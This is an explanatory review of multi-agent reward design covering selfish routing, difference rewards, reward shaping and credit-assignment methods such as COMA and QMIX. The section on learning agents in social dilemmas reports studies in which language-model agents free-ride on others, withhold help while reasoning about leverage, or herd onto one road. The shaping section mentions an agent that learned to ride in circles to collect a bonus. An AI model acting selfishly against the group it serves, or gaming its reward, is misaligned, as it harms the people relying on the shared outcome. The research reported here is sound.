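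The overall figure is reassuring mainly because 57% of the students used public transport, where individual route choice matters less. For cars, the limit of 1.86 is consistent with either a large loss or almost none. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) also compared car trips with Google's times for heavy traffic, and the ratio fell to 1.40. The students were not exactly at equilibrium. Those who always used the same means of transport took the same route 94% of the time, but among students who were not the fastest, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest comparable student.

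The highest of these estimates is for Eastern Massachusetts, with an average of about 1.5 according to Monnot and colleagues. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) inferred both travel demand and drivers' cost functions from traffic data there. The range of estimates, from 1.05 to 1.5, probably reflects differences in method as much as differences between cities.

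### Why the loss depends on demand

Measured losses are usually below the worst case because the worst case needs a particular amount of traffic. In Pigou's example, five cars lose nothing, since the best plan also puts all five on the variable road. With ten cars, the worst equilibrium takes 10 car-hours and the optimum takes 7.5, a loss of 2.5. With 100 cars, the totals are 100 and 97.5, so the loss is still 2.5 car-hours, but the ratio of equilibrium to optimum falls from 1.33 to 1.03.

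Youn and colleagues explain the same pattern for any linear delay a·f + b, where f is the traffic on a road and b is the delay when it is empty. The equilibrium minimises the sum of ½a·f² + b·f over all roads, while the optimum minimises the sum of a·f² + b·f. In light traffic the b terms dominate, so the two sums are nearly equal. In heavy traffic the squared terms dominate, so the second sum is about twice the first and nearly the same traffic pattern minimises both. The equilibrium and the optimum differ most in between, when the delay from congestion is about as large as the delay on an empty road.

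This does not always hold. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) constructed a three-road network in which the price of anarchy stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

Drivers' habits may also limit the damage. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) assumes that commuters consider only routes nearly as short as the shortest. That rules out Pigou's example, where one road takes almost no time when empty and the other always takes an hour.

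A low price of anarchy does not mean that traffic flows well. If a city is so jammed that even a perfect routing plan would barely help, its price of anarchy is close to 1. This problem, which Monnot and colleagues warn about, is a reason to judge a routing system by total delay as well as by its distance from the optimum.

Navigation apps could push real traffic closer to the selfish equilibrium because they tell each driver the quickest route. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated a freeway near Pasadena and the local roads beside it. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway even though the local roads were faster. As more drivers used apps, travel times on the different routes converged. App users gain at first, but the equilibrium they approach need not be efficient for the city.

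### When learning agents do worse than the equilibrium

The price of anarchy describes agents that have reached an equilibrium, which learning agents may never do. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues) studies a standard learning rule that gradually shifts choices towards routes that have performed well. As demand rises, the agents start to switch back and forth between routes and then behave chaotically, with large losses. Bounds that assume an equilibrium can therefore be too optimistic.

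Agents built on the same language model can also do worse together because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. An even split, which is both the best outcome and an equilibrium, takes everyone 60 minutes. When the agents heard each day which road had been less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many other drivers might switch to the less-crowded road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and trips averaged 95 minutes.

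When the agents split 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents failed to coordinate because they all made the same wrong prediction about each other. Selfishness does not explain the result, since a selfish agent would have switched. CityNav's regional agents apparently share one set of weights and read similar traffic descriptions, so they could herd in a similar way. But the effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also shifted away from the recommended road after the warning, but they did not lock onto one road, and neither did the GPT agents with reasoning switched on.

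Groups of people given the same warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

In other experiments, the learning agents do better than the people. In some runs of *RouteRL* (2025), a framework for simulating human commuters alongside self-driving cars that learn their routes, the self-driving cars arrived earlier than human drivers. Their advantage shrank as their share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), self-serving cars filled the best routes, and human drivers lost time on some journeys but not on others. Tests with few self-driving cars can therefore make selfish routing look better than it would be with many.

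### Learning agents in social dilemmas

Traffic is one case of a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Leibo and colleagues brought such dilemmas into modern reinforcement learning with *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In their game Wolfpack, two learning agents hunt prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are near. How often the wolves learned to hunt together depended on that distance and on the size of the group bonus. The environment also affected how cooperative the learned policies were in a second game, Gathering, so the learning algorithm alone did not determine cooperation in these experiments.

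In most recent experiments, researchers describe a game in a language model's prompt and do not train the model on the game's payoffs. The model already has habits from its original training, so the results show the habits a model such as CityNav's might bring to a task before any reward training, not what it would learn from a particular reward.

A common test is the public goods game. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players each decide whether to contribute their points to a common pot. The pot doubles, and all four share it equally. Each point contributed returns half a point to the player who gave it but two points to the group as a whole. The table shows how often models contributed in 100 single-round trials.

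| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, but when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason step by step, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. A designer who compared agents only within a mixed group would therefore pick o1, even though it lowers the group's total.

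Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a 15-round game with seven agents, who could join a group whose members reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens on average and o1-mini 5.4. o1-mini's outputs described its goal as maximising its own payoff, although the prompts did not specify a goal. By contrast, the reasoning model o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

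Results from newer models make it harder to blame reasoning itself for low cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. Some of this cooperation is conditional. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds of a ten-round game but never in the last, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

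One plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the choice with the highest payoff for itself, and that this does harm only when that choice is selfish. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports this with a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player and for both together. Its three reasoning models, from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 generations, cooperated every time, but the non-reasoning models did not always cooperate. If this explanation is right, reward design matters more as agents become more capable.

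Conflicting rewards do not explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), o3 withheld help from other agents even though it would have lost nothing by helping. It often mentioned leverage and bargaining positions in its reasoning, although the payoffs gave it no reason to bargain.

Too little foresight can also ruin a shared resource. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution, few models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failed because they could not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. Better reasoning should help prevent such failures, even if it encourages free-riding in a single-round game.

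More information about the past does not reliably help either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout always contributed to a public good when it saw no earlier rounds, but only 70% of the time when it saw the last 80 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B contributed every time in both conditions.

Group size matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. When the users played in large groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and total earnings fell to a low level. In the public goods version, a contribution of one unit returns half a unit to the giver in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.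 Copying high earners works much like training on an individual reward, because both favour strategies that earn more for the individual, even if they lower the total.

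## Local rewards designed to agree with the global objective

Selfish drivers crowd the quick road because their own travel times don't include the delay they cause others. A designer who writes the agents' rewards can add that delay. The aim is to give each agent a reward that it can learn from and that rises only when the whole network does better.

### Alignment and learnability

Write z for the choices of all the agents together, G(z) for the global objective and gᵢ(z) for agent i's reward. Take any two joint choices z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does. The reward is aligned if, for every such pair,

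gᵢ(z′) > gᵢ(z) exactly when G(z′) > G(z)

In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) study "collectives", groups of agents that each pursue a reward while a designer cares about one overall result. They call such a system "factored" if any change of action that raises an agent's reward also raises the global objective.

Rewards that add up to the global objective are not necessarily aligned with it, as the example of ten cars and two roads shows. A fully shared reward, gᵢ = G, is aligned by definition, but each agent's reward then also depends on everything the other agents do. Wolpert and Tumer therefore add a second requirement, learnability, meaning that an agent's reward should respond mainly to its own action. In *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2005) measure learnability by dividing how much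 the reward changes when agent i alone acts differently by how much it changes when all the other agents do.

Suppose a city has 100 copies of the two-road problem, each with its own ten cars, and every car tosses a coin to pick a road. One car's choice changes the city's total by at most 0.9 car-hours, while the other cars' coin tosses make that total vary from morning to morning with a standard deviation of about 3.4 car-hours. A car that learns from the shared reward has to detect its own effect in that noise.

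Agogino and Tumer also replace the yes-or-no definition of alignment with a degree, the share of an agent's possible changes that move its own reward and the global objective in the same direction. They measured alignment and learnability for thirty simulated rovers that observe points of interest, where only the closest observation of each point counts towards the global objective. One candidate reward credited each rover with everything it observed, even if another rover was closer. This reward has perfect learnability because it doesn't depend on the other rovers, but in some situations it agreed with the global objective less often than chance.

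The measurements require only a sample of situations and no training. In the harder of two environments, Agogino and Tumer found that measuring was a hundred times faster than picking a reward by trial. A designer could check CityNav's individual reward the same way, by simulating alternative paths for a sample of cars and counting how often a better score coincides with less citywide delay.

### The difference reward

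The difference reward keeps the alignment of a shared reward and removes much of its noise. It is the global objective minus what the global objective would be without agent i:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without i)

The proof that it is aligned takes three steps.

1. Let agent i change its action while all the others keep theirs.
2. The second term contains only the other agents' choices, so it stays the same.
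3. The change in Dᵢ therefore equals the change in G, and one rises exactly when the other does.

Wolpert and Tumer named this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived.

In the ten-car example, x cars on the variable road take x/10 hours each, or x²/10 car-hours together. Without one of them, the total would be (x − 1)²/10. The x-th car therefore adds (2x − 1)/10 hours, counting both its own travel time and the delay it causes the others. On the other road, a car always adds one hour.

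| Car joining the variable road | Its own travel time (minutes) | Delay to the others (minutes) | Time added to the total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| 5th | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| 6th | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| 9th | 54 | 48 | 102 |

Under the difference reward, a fifth car gains by joining (54 minutes against 60), but a sixth would not (66 against 60). The cars therefore settle at five on each road, and total travel time falls from 9.1 or 10 car-hours in the selfish equilibria to the optimum of 7.5.

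Economists reach the same result with a marginal-cost toll, which charges each driver for the delay in the third column. Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of replacing an agent's goal. A toll adds a charge to a cost the driver already bears, but the designer of a learning agent can write the whole reward.

Clarke payments, from the theory of auctions and public decisions, are closely related to difference rewards. They charge each participant for the loss that its presence causes everyone else. A Clarke payment compares the outcome with the best arrangement the others could have reached without the participant, while the difference reward holds their choices fixed. Clarke payments also give people a reason to report their preferences truthfully, whereas a designer who sets the rewards of software agents usually has no private preferences to uncover.

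In the city of 100 road pairs, the difference reward makes learning much easier. A car on the one-hour road always scores −1, and the score of a car on the variable road varies by only about 0.3 hours. A car learning from the shared reward would need about 250 times as many mornings to compare its two roads with the same precision.

The difference reward's benefit depends on how the trainer collects its samples. GRPO compares several answers to the same situation. If the trainer tests them in copies of one simulated morning, with every other agent's choices held fixed, the subtracted term is the same for every answer and cancels out, so the shared reward and the difference reward give identical advantages. The difference reward helps when the other agents' behaviour varies between samples.

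### What replaces the missing agent

Removing a regional agent is harder than removing a car from a road, because it would strand the agent's cars at the district border. The designer can instead replace the agent's action with a fixed default, such as sending every car along the shortest path. The proof still holds because the default does not depend on what the agent did.

Another option is to subtract the average result over all the actions the agent could have taken. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call this the "aristocrat utility" and show that, under mild approximations, it has the highest learnability of any reward of this form. Counterfactual baselines, a later method for dividing credit for a joint result, use a similar average.

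The choice of replacement can greatly affect performance. Tumer and Wolpert gave 100 agents one imprecise measuring device each, and each agent decided whether to include its device in a set. The goal was for the errors of the chosen devices to cancel out. Agents that learned from the average-action version did best, and those that learned from the shared reward had difficulty learning at all. Between the two was a simple search that kept a random new set whenever it beat the best so far. With 1,000 agents, the average-action version beat the search by a factor of up to twenty. Agents whose reward used a fixed default improved with system size only about as much as random choice did, even though their reward was also aligned.

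Delayed effects complicate the proof. Suppose the Market agent sends cars into Riverside at 8:00 and the Riverside agent reacts at 8:10. If the trainer deletes Market's decision from the record but keeps Riverside's reaction, the subtracted term still depends on what Market did, so changing Market's action no longer changes its reward and the global objective by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to delete everything the action later affected. Restarting the simulation at 8:00 with a default action would also work. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) warns that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some problems, and delayed effects could be one cause.

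### Tests on data networks and air traffic

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks of five to eighteen routers, including several that show Braess's paradox. The comparison method sent each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet, using exact knowledge of recent loads. In their method, each router learned from an approximate difference reward, which was the cost of all traffic minus the cost with all traffic to the same destination removed. The table shows the average cost per packet in one network before and after they added a link.

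| Load | Cheapest path, without link | Cheapest path, with link | Difference reward, without link | Difference reward, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

At loads of 3 and 4, the new link made selfish routing worse. Routers with the difference reward still benefited at a load of 3 and lost only slightly at 4. Across all the networks and loads that Wolpert and Tumer report, extra links raised costs in 18 of 26 cases under selfish routing, by up to 31%, and in 5 of 26 under the difference reward, by up to 7%.

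However, the routers' learning algorithm only looked up the most similar past situation, and for about half of the decisions Wolpert and Tumer replaced it with an exact calculation that used full knowledge of the network. Without that calculation, the routers did about as well as selfish routing on the network in the table and worse on the largest one, so the aligned reward did little good when the agents could not learn to maximise it.

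These tests compare the difference reward with selfish routing but not with the shared reward. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compares the difference and shared rewards on the "bar problem", in which agents choose a night to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor crowded. Both rewards led to the best possible attendance, but in one version the shared reward took 1,250 simulated weeks, more than four times as long as the difference reward.

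Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested difference rewards on a larger problem using FACET, a NASA simulator of American airspace. Each agent sets how far apart aircraft must fly as they approach one point on the flight map. Wider spacing relieves congestion ahead but delays the aircraft behind. The global objective penalizes delay and congestion equally.

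Computing exact difference rewards here requires one simulator run for the real outcome and another with each agent removed, so each learning step with 20 agents takes 21 runs. Tumer and Agogino therefore also tried an estimate. For every spacing an agent had tried, they recorded the average number of aircraft in each sector, then used those averages to predict the traffic if the agent had behaved in its average way. The known penalty formula converts this prediction into a score without another simulator run. The table gives results for 300 aircraft and two congested areas, averaged over 30 trials. Scores closer to zero are better.

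| Method | Simulator runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many random policies | 2,100 | −639.0 |
| Shared reward | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | −219.9 |

With the same number of simulator runs, the estimated difference reward cut the penalty by 44% compared with the shared reward. It also beat the exact version, which completed only 100 learning steps in that many runs. The exact version did slightly better only when it had 21 times as many runs. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let agents hold aircraft on the ground and reroute them, and report up to 80% less congestion than with a shared reward.

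The estimate worked because the simulator's output, a count of aircraft, was roughly the sum of the agents' separate contributions. City traffic fits a sum less well because one blocked junction can stop cars sent by several agents. An exact calculation for 3,000 controlled cars in CityNav would take 3,000 extra simulations for every joint decision. Rewarding whole regions instead of single cars would reduce this to one extra simulation per region.

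### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Even an aligned reward may arrive too late to guide an agent, for example if a car is scored only on arrival. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but a poorly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns. Devlin and colleagues recall an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination received a small bonus for every moment it stayed upright, and learned to ride in circles.

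Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising it looks. Each move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner shrinks each later reward relative to the one before. Over a run of T moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

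(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best.

For a car travelling from Harbour to Hill, the potential could be minus the estimated minutes remaining, with −30 in Harbour, −20 in Riverside, −12 in Market and 0 in Hill. With γ = 1, the car earns bonuses of 18 and 12 on the route through Market, and 10 and 20 on the route through Riverside, for a total of 30 either way. A detour from Market to Riverside and back earns −8 and then +8, so driving in circles adds no net bonus.

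An idling penalty such as CityNav's lacks this property because the minutes a car spends stopped add up and never cancel. Suppose one route takes 12 minutes, including 4 stopped, and another takes 14 minutes without stopping. If the reward is minus travel time minus one point per minute stopped, the routes score −16 and −14, and the agent learns the slower one. Choosing it makes sense if the city cares about stops for their own sake, but then the global objective should penalize them too.

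The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the bonus and the learner use the same discount factor. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used a factor of 1 in the bonus and 0.95 in most of the learning, and found that the mismatch had little practical effect. Telescoping also limits what shaping can do for GRPO. If the trainer compares the total scores of several trips from the same starting point, a bonus with γ = 1 adds the same amount to each total and so doesn't change the comparison. Shaping can help only a learner that uses the intermediate rewards individually.

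### Shaping with several agents

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the guarantee to multiple agents. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Shaping adds the same constant to the return of each of its policies, so its best reply stays the same. An equilibrium is a set of mutual best replies, so the shaped and unshaped problems have the same equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that any bonus of another form changes the equilibria of at least some games.

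The guarantee does not cover which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that, for standard learners, shaping has the same effect as setting the agent's initial value estimates to the potentials. Those estimates influence what the agent tries first, and so what the other agents experience. If Harbour and Market can coordinate on either a fast bridge or a slow one, a potential that favours the slow bridge could lead both to settle there, even though using the fast bridge would still be an equilibrium.

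Shaping that preserves the equilibria does not help if they are all bad. If each car is rewarded only for its own travel time, such shaping would still leave nine or ten of the ten cars on the variable road. Adding one agent's reward to another's, however, changes the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium if each player receives the sum of both payoffs. The designer of a traffic system would therefore align the rewards first and use shaping only to speed up learning.

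Devlin and colleagues tested difference rewards combined with potential-based shaping on 100 agents that each choose one of five beach sections, where a section is most pleasant with seven visitors. Agents did worst with individual rewards, better with the shared reward, and better still with difference rewards. Adding a well-chosen potential to the difference reward made learning 23.8 times faster. A badly chosen potential, which attracted agents to slightly overcrowded sections, lowered their final performance.

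In a second test, four agents looked for valuable points on a grid. Individual rewards did as well as difference rewards on the small grid and significantly better on a grid 100 squares wide. Devlin and colleagues explain that the agents on the small grid rarely worked against each other, so a clear individual signal was more valuable than perfect alignment. Difference rewards with shaping still did best on both grids, and on the large one they did 196% better than difference rewards without it.

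More recent systems learn the potential during training. *MARS-RA* (2026), which trains teams of embodied agents, converts changing estimates of each agent's contribution into potentials, so a mistaken estimate can slow learning but does not change the equilibria.

### Poor equilibria and the guarantees of utility design

With aligned rewards, the best joint choice is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it by changing its own choice alone. But there can also be worse equilibria. Tumer and Wolpert note that agents at an equilibrium have maximised the global objective only with respect to changes by one agent at a time. Leaving a worse equilibrium may require two agents to change their choices together.

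Suppose two crews each clear one blocked road. Crew 1 can clear the bridge, which saves the city 11 hours, or the tunnel, which saves 10. Crew 2 can clear the bridge or a side street, which saves 1. If crew 1 takes the bridge and crew 2 the side street, the city saves 12 hours. Crew 1 would lower the total by switching to the tunnel, and crew 2 would add nothing by switching to the bridge, which crew 1 is already clearing. Under either the difference reward or a fully shared reward, neither crew gains by switching alone, so both stay where they are, although clearing the tunnel and the bridge would save 21 hours.

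Utility design, a branch of game theory, is the study of how bad such equilibria can be and which rewards improve the worst case. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) study problems in which each agent selects some resources and the value of a resource depends only on how many agents select it. One of their examples is assigning vehicles to targets, which they hit with some probability. If each vehicle's reward is its marginal contribution, which is the difference reward for this problem, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value.

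Rewards that depart from the global objective can give stronger guarantees. In the example of the crews, suppose each crew receives half a road's value when both clear it. Crew 2 can then earn 5.5 at the bridge but only 1 on the side street, so it joins crew 1. An aligned reward would have ruled out this move, because it lowers the city's saving from 12 hours to 11. Crew 1 now earns 5.5 at the bridge and could earn 10 at the tunnel, so it moves there, and the crews save all 21 hours.

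Martin Gairing showed in 2009 that a more refined rule of this kind guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%, in covering problems, where a resource yields its full value once any agent selects it. Jason Marden and Adam Wierman developed the approach for a wider class of allocation problems. Paccagnan and colleagues turned the search for the best rule into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program has only n + 1 variables for n agents, and the designer does not need to know which resources each agent will be able to choose.

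A reward with a better worst case can do worse in easy cases. Suppose crew 1 can clear only the bridge and the side street now saves 5 hours. The best plan sends crew 2 to the side street and saves 16 hours. The difference reward produces this plan because crew 2 adds nothing at the bridge and 5 hours on the side street. Under equal sharing, crew 2 would receive 5.5 at the bridge and only 5 on the side street, so both crews go to the bridge and the city saves only 11 hours.

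## Credit assignment when all agents receive one reward

A difference reward requires an estimate of what would have happened without each agent. Many trainers skip this estimate and give every agent the same network-wide score. This removes any conflict between the agents' rewards but can make learning very slow.

### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

Suppose the shared reward G is the sum of n contributions, one from each agent, which vary independently with the same variance σ²:

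G = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

Variances of independent quantities add up, so G has variance nσ², and one agent's part explains 1/n of it. The covariance of Xᵢ with G is σ², because the other contributions are unrelated to Xᵢ. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between an agent's own contribution and its reward:

σ² / (σ · σ√n) = 1/√n

With 4 agents the correlation is 0.5, and with 100 agents it is 0.1.

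If an agent compares two actions by trying each one m times and averaging the shared rewards, the estimated difference has a standard error of about √(2nσ²/m). To reduce that to σ/2, the agent must try each action about 8n times, or 8 times if it works alone and 800 times in a team of 100. All the agents can learn from the same trials, so the total number of trials grows roughly in proportion to n.

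Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no clever algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. In their example, each of n agents has one action that pays 1 and another that pays 0, and the learner sees only the average payment. That average can take n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and the learner can end up with at most that many different policies. With too few trials, there are too few possible policies to include a good one for every arrangement of right and wrong actions. Getting within 0.05 of the best average takes at least

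(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. Bagnell and Ng suggest that a city with 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. Their formula guarantees only about 2,800 days, but that is still more than seven years. If the learner sees individual rewards, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly influences few neighbours and that exploration covers every local situation.

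### Noise and bias

More data can overcome the variance that makes learning from a shared reward slow, but not the bias that individual rewards can introduce. For example, the Market agent saves 5 minutes in its own district by sending traffic into Riverside, where it adds 8 minutes of delay. Under a shared reward, the measured effect of this action varies widely from morning to morning, but its average approaches the true value of −3. Under an individual reward, the agent quickly gets a precise estimate of +5, and extra mornings only increase its confidence in that wrong estimate.

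A biased reward can still be practical when data are scarce. Bagnell and Ng also simulated a network of computers that fail and need rebooting. Agents with individual rewards learned much faster than agents with the global reward, although they had no guarantee of reaching the best joint policy.

An agent can also receive no individual reward for its most useful actions. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment with two locations. Visiting the first gives no reward but makes a reward r available at the second. An agent that visits the first location learns nothing from its own reward, but in a team of n that shares rewards, it receives at least r/n whenever a teammate collects the reward at the second. Sharing therefore helps at first, but in a large team an agent's reward becomes similar whatever it does,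 which makes credit assignment harder.

### COMA's comparison with an agent's other actions

One remedy is to keep the shared reward as the goal but calculate a separate advantage for each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, COMA, which works in three steps.

1. A central critic learns to predict the team's return Q(s, a) from the full situation s and the joint action a. The agents need it only during training.
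2. For agent i, the critic also predicts the return for every other action the agent could have taken, with all the other agents' actions held fixed.
3. The average of these predictions, weighted by the agent's own action probabilities, becomes its baseline.

The advantage is the prediction for the actual joint action minus that baseline:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. Suppose the critic predicts that Market's three routes would save the city 40, 36 and 30 minutes, and Market chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The baseline is 36.8, so the advantages are +3.2, −0.8 and −6.8. If a bad morning at Riverside lowers all three predictions by 20 minutes, Market's advantages stay the same.

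COMA's advantage has the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's "aristocrat utility", but it uses a learned critic instead of extra simulations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the baseline adds no bias because it does not depend on the action the agent took. Errors in the critic's predictions can still bias the result.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view. All agents received the same reward for damage, kills and victories. The table shows the average percentage of battles won. The first column of results is for the better of two versions in which each critic received only its own agent's observations.

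| Team | Independent critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

A central critic alone added 8 to 27 percentage points, and the counterfactual baseline added another 4 to 10. Much of COMA's lead over independent learning therefore came from giving the critic more information.

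### Splitting the team's value with VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition learns a separate value function for each agent and combines them into a prediction of the team's return. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use a plain sum, in a method called VDN:

Q_total = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

Training adjusts the agents' individual action values together until their total matches the observed shared rewards. An action that tends to accompany good team results, whatever the other agents do, gets a high value. Each agent then picks its highest-valued action, and those choices together also maximise the total. Six district agents with ten routes each need to compare only 60 values instead of a million combinations.

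Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN partly to prevent the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration may disrupt the first and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do very little.

A sum of the agents' individual values cannot represent every team reward. Suppose two agents earn 8 if both choose B, 1 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose A. An exact sum would require 0 + 8 to equal 1 + 1, and the best-fitting sum values both choosing B at only 6.5. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) tests VDN, which uses such a sum, by letting the first agent choose between this game and another that always pays 7. VDN chose the game that pays 7, although the agents could have earned 8 in the other.

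The same researchers' method, QMIX, found the 8. It replaces the sum with a learned mixing function f that never decreases when one agent's value rises:

Q_total = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The mixing function is a neural network with no negative weights. A second network sets those weights based on the full situation, so an agent's value can count for more in some situations than in others. Because the mixing function's output never falls when an agent's value rises, each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others, and the trainer can discard the mixing network after training.

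QMIX fails when an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what another agent does. In the table below, Harbour and Market each choose plan A, B or C, and each entry is the number of minutes the city saves.

| | Market: A | Market: B | Market: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harbour: A** | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| **Harbour: B** | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Harbour: C** | −20 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A is Harbour's best choice if Market also picks A and its worst otherwise, but QMIX has to rank A the same way in both cases. If it ranks A last, its best fit puts −14 in all five cells that involve A, for a total squared error of 720. If it ranks A first, its best fit puts 10 in the top-left cell and −10 everywhere else, for an error of 800. QMIX's training objective therefore favours the first fit, and the agents get 0 instead of the 10 they would get by both picking A.

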